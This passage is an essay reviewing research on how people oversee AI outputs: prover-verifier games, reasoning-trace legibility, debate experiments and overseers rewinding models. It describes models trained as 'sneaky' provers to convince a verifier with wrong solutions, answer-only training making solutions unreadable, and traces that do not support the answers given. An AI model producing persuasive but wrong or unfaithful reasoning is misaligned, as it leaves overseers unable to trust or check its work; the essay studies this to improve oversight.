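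The reviewer in this example doesn't need to know why the product has the entries it has. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) similarly considers correctness more important than understanding in high-stakes settings. This seems right when the claim being checked is exactly the one that matters.

Sometimes it is better for the reviewer not to learn more. An employer would have to read a patient's medical records to understand fully why he is fit for work. Chiesa and colleagues list recent leaks of data that people had entrusted to AI systems. DeepSeek left a database of over a million log entries, including chat histories, accessible without a password. Data brokers reportedly sold searchable chatbot transcripts that contained patient information entered by healthcare workers. The theorem by Chiesa and colleagues rules out a general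 method for hiding such data when the check needs an outside judge, but secrecy is still just as desirable.

### What a verdict leaves out

Guan and colleagues imagine a language model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the company broke each law on a list. A reviewer who becomes certain that every answer is right may still not notice that the list omits an important law. She also can't say what an answer would have been if one contract had been worded differently, or which of the company's habits led to the violations. If the model later makes mistakes, she won't know what kind to look for or how to correct them.

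Someone who thinks verdicts are enough could reply that the model can prove these claims too, for instance that the list contains every law in a certain statute book. But a person must first suspect that the list is incomplete, and must know enough law to say what a complete list would be. Similarly, with a Lean proof, someone still has to judge whether the formal statement is the right one.

The person who writes the specification need not be the person who checks the answers. For example, lawyers can write the specification, and clerks with no legal training can check the answers. This works as long as there are enough lawyers. But many professionals learn their work by reviewing cases, so a process that lets people review without understanding may also leave fewer people who can write the next specification. The case for understanding is therefore much stronger for an institution as a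 whole than for each reviewer in it.

### Forty-five seconds per solution

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether training can make a model's solutions easier to check, which they call making them more legible. Their models came from the GPT-4 family and solved grade-school maths problems.

Researchers first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. It got better at the problems, but its solutions became longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They judged solutions from before the training reliably, but were slower and less accurate with later ones. Rewarding only the answers was enough to make the solutions hard to read, even though nobody had trained the model to hide anything.

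To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model against a much smaller verifier, in one main run a thousandth of its size. In each round, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The researchers then told the larger model to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". They rewarded it for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when it was helpful, and with incorrect ones when it was sneaky. Over several rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky ones, although this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed.

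The same things therefore affected the contractors and the small verifier, although the contractors had no contact with it. Kirchner and colleagues found this surprising. It suggests that small models can stand in for people when the aim is to make solutions checkable. But the contractors only judged solutions, and their reported accuracy and speed don't show whether they could have solved the next problem better themselves.

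A verifier can also be right for the wrong reason. One variant of the training gave convincing solutions no credit if they didn't fit the assigned role, and it worked worse. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly came to differ in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to judge the mathematics.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained for checkable solutions solved about 60 per cent of the problems, compared with 80 per cent for the one trained only on answers. Kim and Lee avoid most of this loss of accuracy by using two models. A solver is trained only to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution in a form that a small verifier can check. On 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0 per cent right and the translated solutions 56.9 per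 cent, while Kim and Lee's version of the original method got 22.3 per cent. Part of that gap may be because the original method gave the model no room to think before it wrote its proof. Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people.

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, even if it gets there by a completely different route. A good translation might therefore help a reader understand the problem, perhaps better than the solver's own working would. But it can't be relied on to show how the solver found the answer, which an overseer worried about the solver would want to know.

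### Reading the model's own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read this reasoning trace. In four user studies reported in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated how well they could follow each step. Traces from DeepSeek R1 scored 3.46, verifiably correct reasoning scored 4.84, and summaries and explanations of the R1 traces scored in between.

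These ratings record how clear the traces seemed to readers. *ReTrace* (2025), which compares ways of displaying traces, tested comprehension more directly by asking readers, for example, to summarise the model's strategy and to find the step at which the model became confident in its answer.

A reader can understand a trace perfectly and still not know why the answer is right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports an experiment with maths problems for which a program can check every step of a trace. Some models learned from traces that had been swapped between unrelated problems. They correctly answered 82 per cent of problems like those in their training but never produced a valid trace. An overseer who studied one of their traces would be reading a derivation that doesn't support the answer. The models may still have done useful reasoning internally that didn't appear in the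 text.

Another way to test a trace is to see what a reader can do with it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives weaker models the beginning of a stronger model's trace and measures how much it helps them. Across 84,396 traces from 12 models, the leading open models did relatively poorly on this measure. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) makes a similar comparison and also counts the cases in which another model's reasoning turns a right answer into a wrong one. This matters because a trace that changes many answers may be persuasive without being instructive.

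### Before and after a debate

We can likewise ask what human overseers can do after an exchange that they couldn't do before. To find out, we can adapt the imaginary examination that compared real sessions with simulated ones. One group takes part in the exchange with the model, while a control group is told only the correct verdict. Both groups then work on new problems without the model. If the first group does better, the exchange must have given them something beyond the verdict. If the groups do equally well, they may still differ in some ability that nobody tested.

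In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments fairly close to this design. Non-experts first chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, in three turns of at most 100 words. Afterwards, some answered the same question again and others answered a related one. In a comparison condition called consultancy, another group talked to a single model that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

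| Session | Final question | Right before (%) | Right after (%) | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | The same | 41.3 | 57.6 | 0.028 |
| Debate | A related one | 50.6 | 58.4 | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | The same | 51.3 | 48.8 | 1.0 |

Here $p$ is the probability of a change at least this large if the session made no difference, presumably corrected for the number of comparisons. Debate clearly helped people with the question that the models had debated. They started out wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing, and were still wrong more than two times in five afterward.

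The related question is the one that matters for understanding. Carro and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the benefit transfers to it. Judging by the percentages, the group had 89 people, and seven more of them were right at the end than at the beginning. Chance alone could easily produce such a change. The final question also differed from the first, so it may simply have been easier.

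Even a clear gain would be hard to interpret. In one example, a judge initially believes that supersonic aircraft never existed. The debate is about American policy in the 1970s, and the related question is whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A judge who had learned only that supersonic airliners once carried passengers could answer it. Comparison with a control group told only that fact would show whether the debate taught anything more.

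AI judges responded differently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance ($p=0.068$). So although small models predicted which maths solutions people would find easy to check, models can't generally replace people in a test of what people learn.

### Overseers who can rewind

An overseer who runs a model on her own computer can rewind it to an earlier state, which an ordinary verifier can't do to its prover. Guan and colleagues define their proofs so that the verifier can request the model's reply to any sequence of messages. Rewinding the model has much the same effect as questioning a second copy that can't communicate with the first.

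Rewinding makes it easier to become convinced, but it also removes the secrecy of many zero-knowledge proofs. *Verification in ML* (Kolli and Anand, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives an example with a Rubik's cube. The prover claims that a scrambled cube can be solved in at most 20 moves. She picks one of the many such solutions at random and shows the verifier the position it reaches halfway. The verifier tosses a coin and asks for either the moves that lead to this position or the moves from there to the solved cube. An overseer who can rewind asks for the first ten moves, restores the prover to its state before the request, and asks for the last ten. The overseer then has the whole solution, just as two answers about the same graph $H$ reveal the secret renaming in the isomorphism protocol.

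Cryptographers can protect a prover against this with resettable zero-knowledge proofs. Roughly, the verifier first commits to its question, and the prover computes her random choices from that commitment and a secret key. If the verifier rewinds her and sends the same commitment, she shows the same halfway position, but the verifier can only ask the same question again. If it sends a new commitment, she picks a new solution with a different halfway position, so the two halves don't fit together. Rewinding therefore gives the verifier no more than a new session would.

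This works for a smart card that a thief can restart but not open. It offers little protection against an overseer who controls the computer running the model, because she can look for the key in that computer's memory. She may therefore be able to extract a witness even from a model designed to resist rewinding.

But a witness isn't an explanation. The overseer who has extracted all 20 moves can solve this cube but is no better prepared to solve another one. She doesn't know what the moves have in common with other solutions or why they come in that order. On Hills's account, someone who understood the solution could apply the same ideas to similar cases. The extractor recovers what makes the claim easy to check, and there may be no further idea to recover.

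An overseer can use rewinding to learn more than just the witness if she changes the question each time. Suppose the model from Guan and colleagues' legal example says a company broke a certain law and gives one contract as the reason. She can restore the model to a state before it read the records, reword the contract, and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. The restored model has no record of its first answer, so it can't tailor the new one to it. She can also write down a prediction before each run. If her predictions about new changes improve, she has learned something about how the model decides, though the model may still be wrong about the law. Guan and colleagues' experiment didn't involve such predictions, because its verifier was a program that only had to accept or reject.
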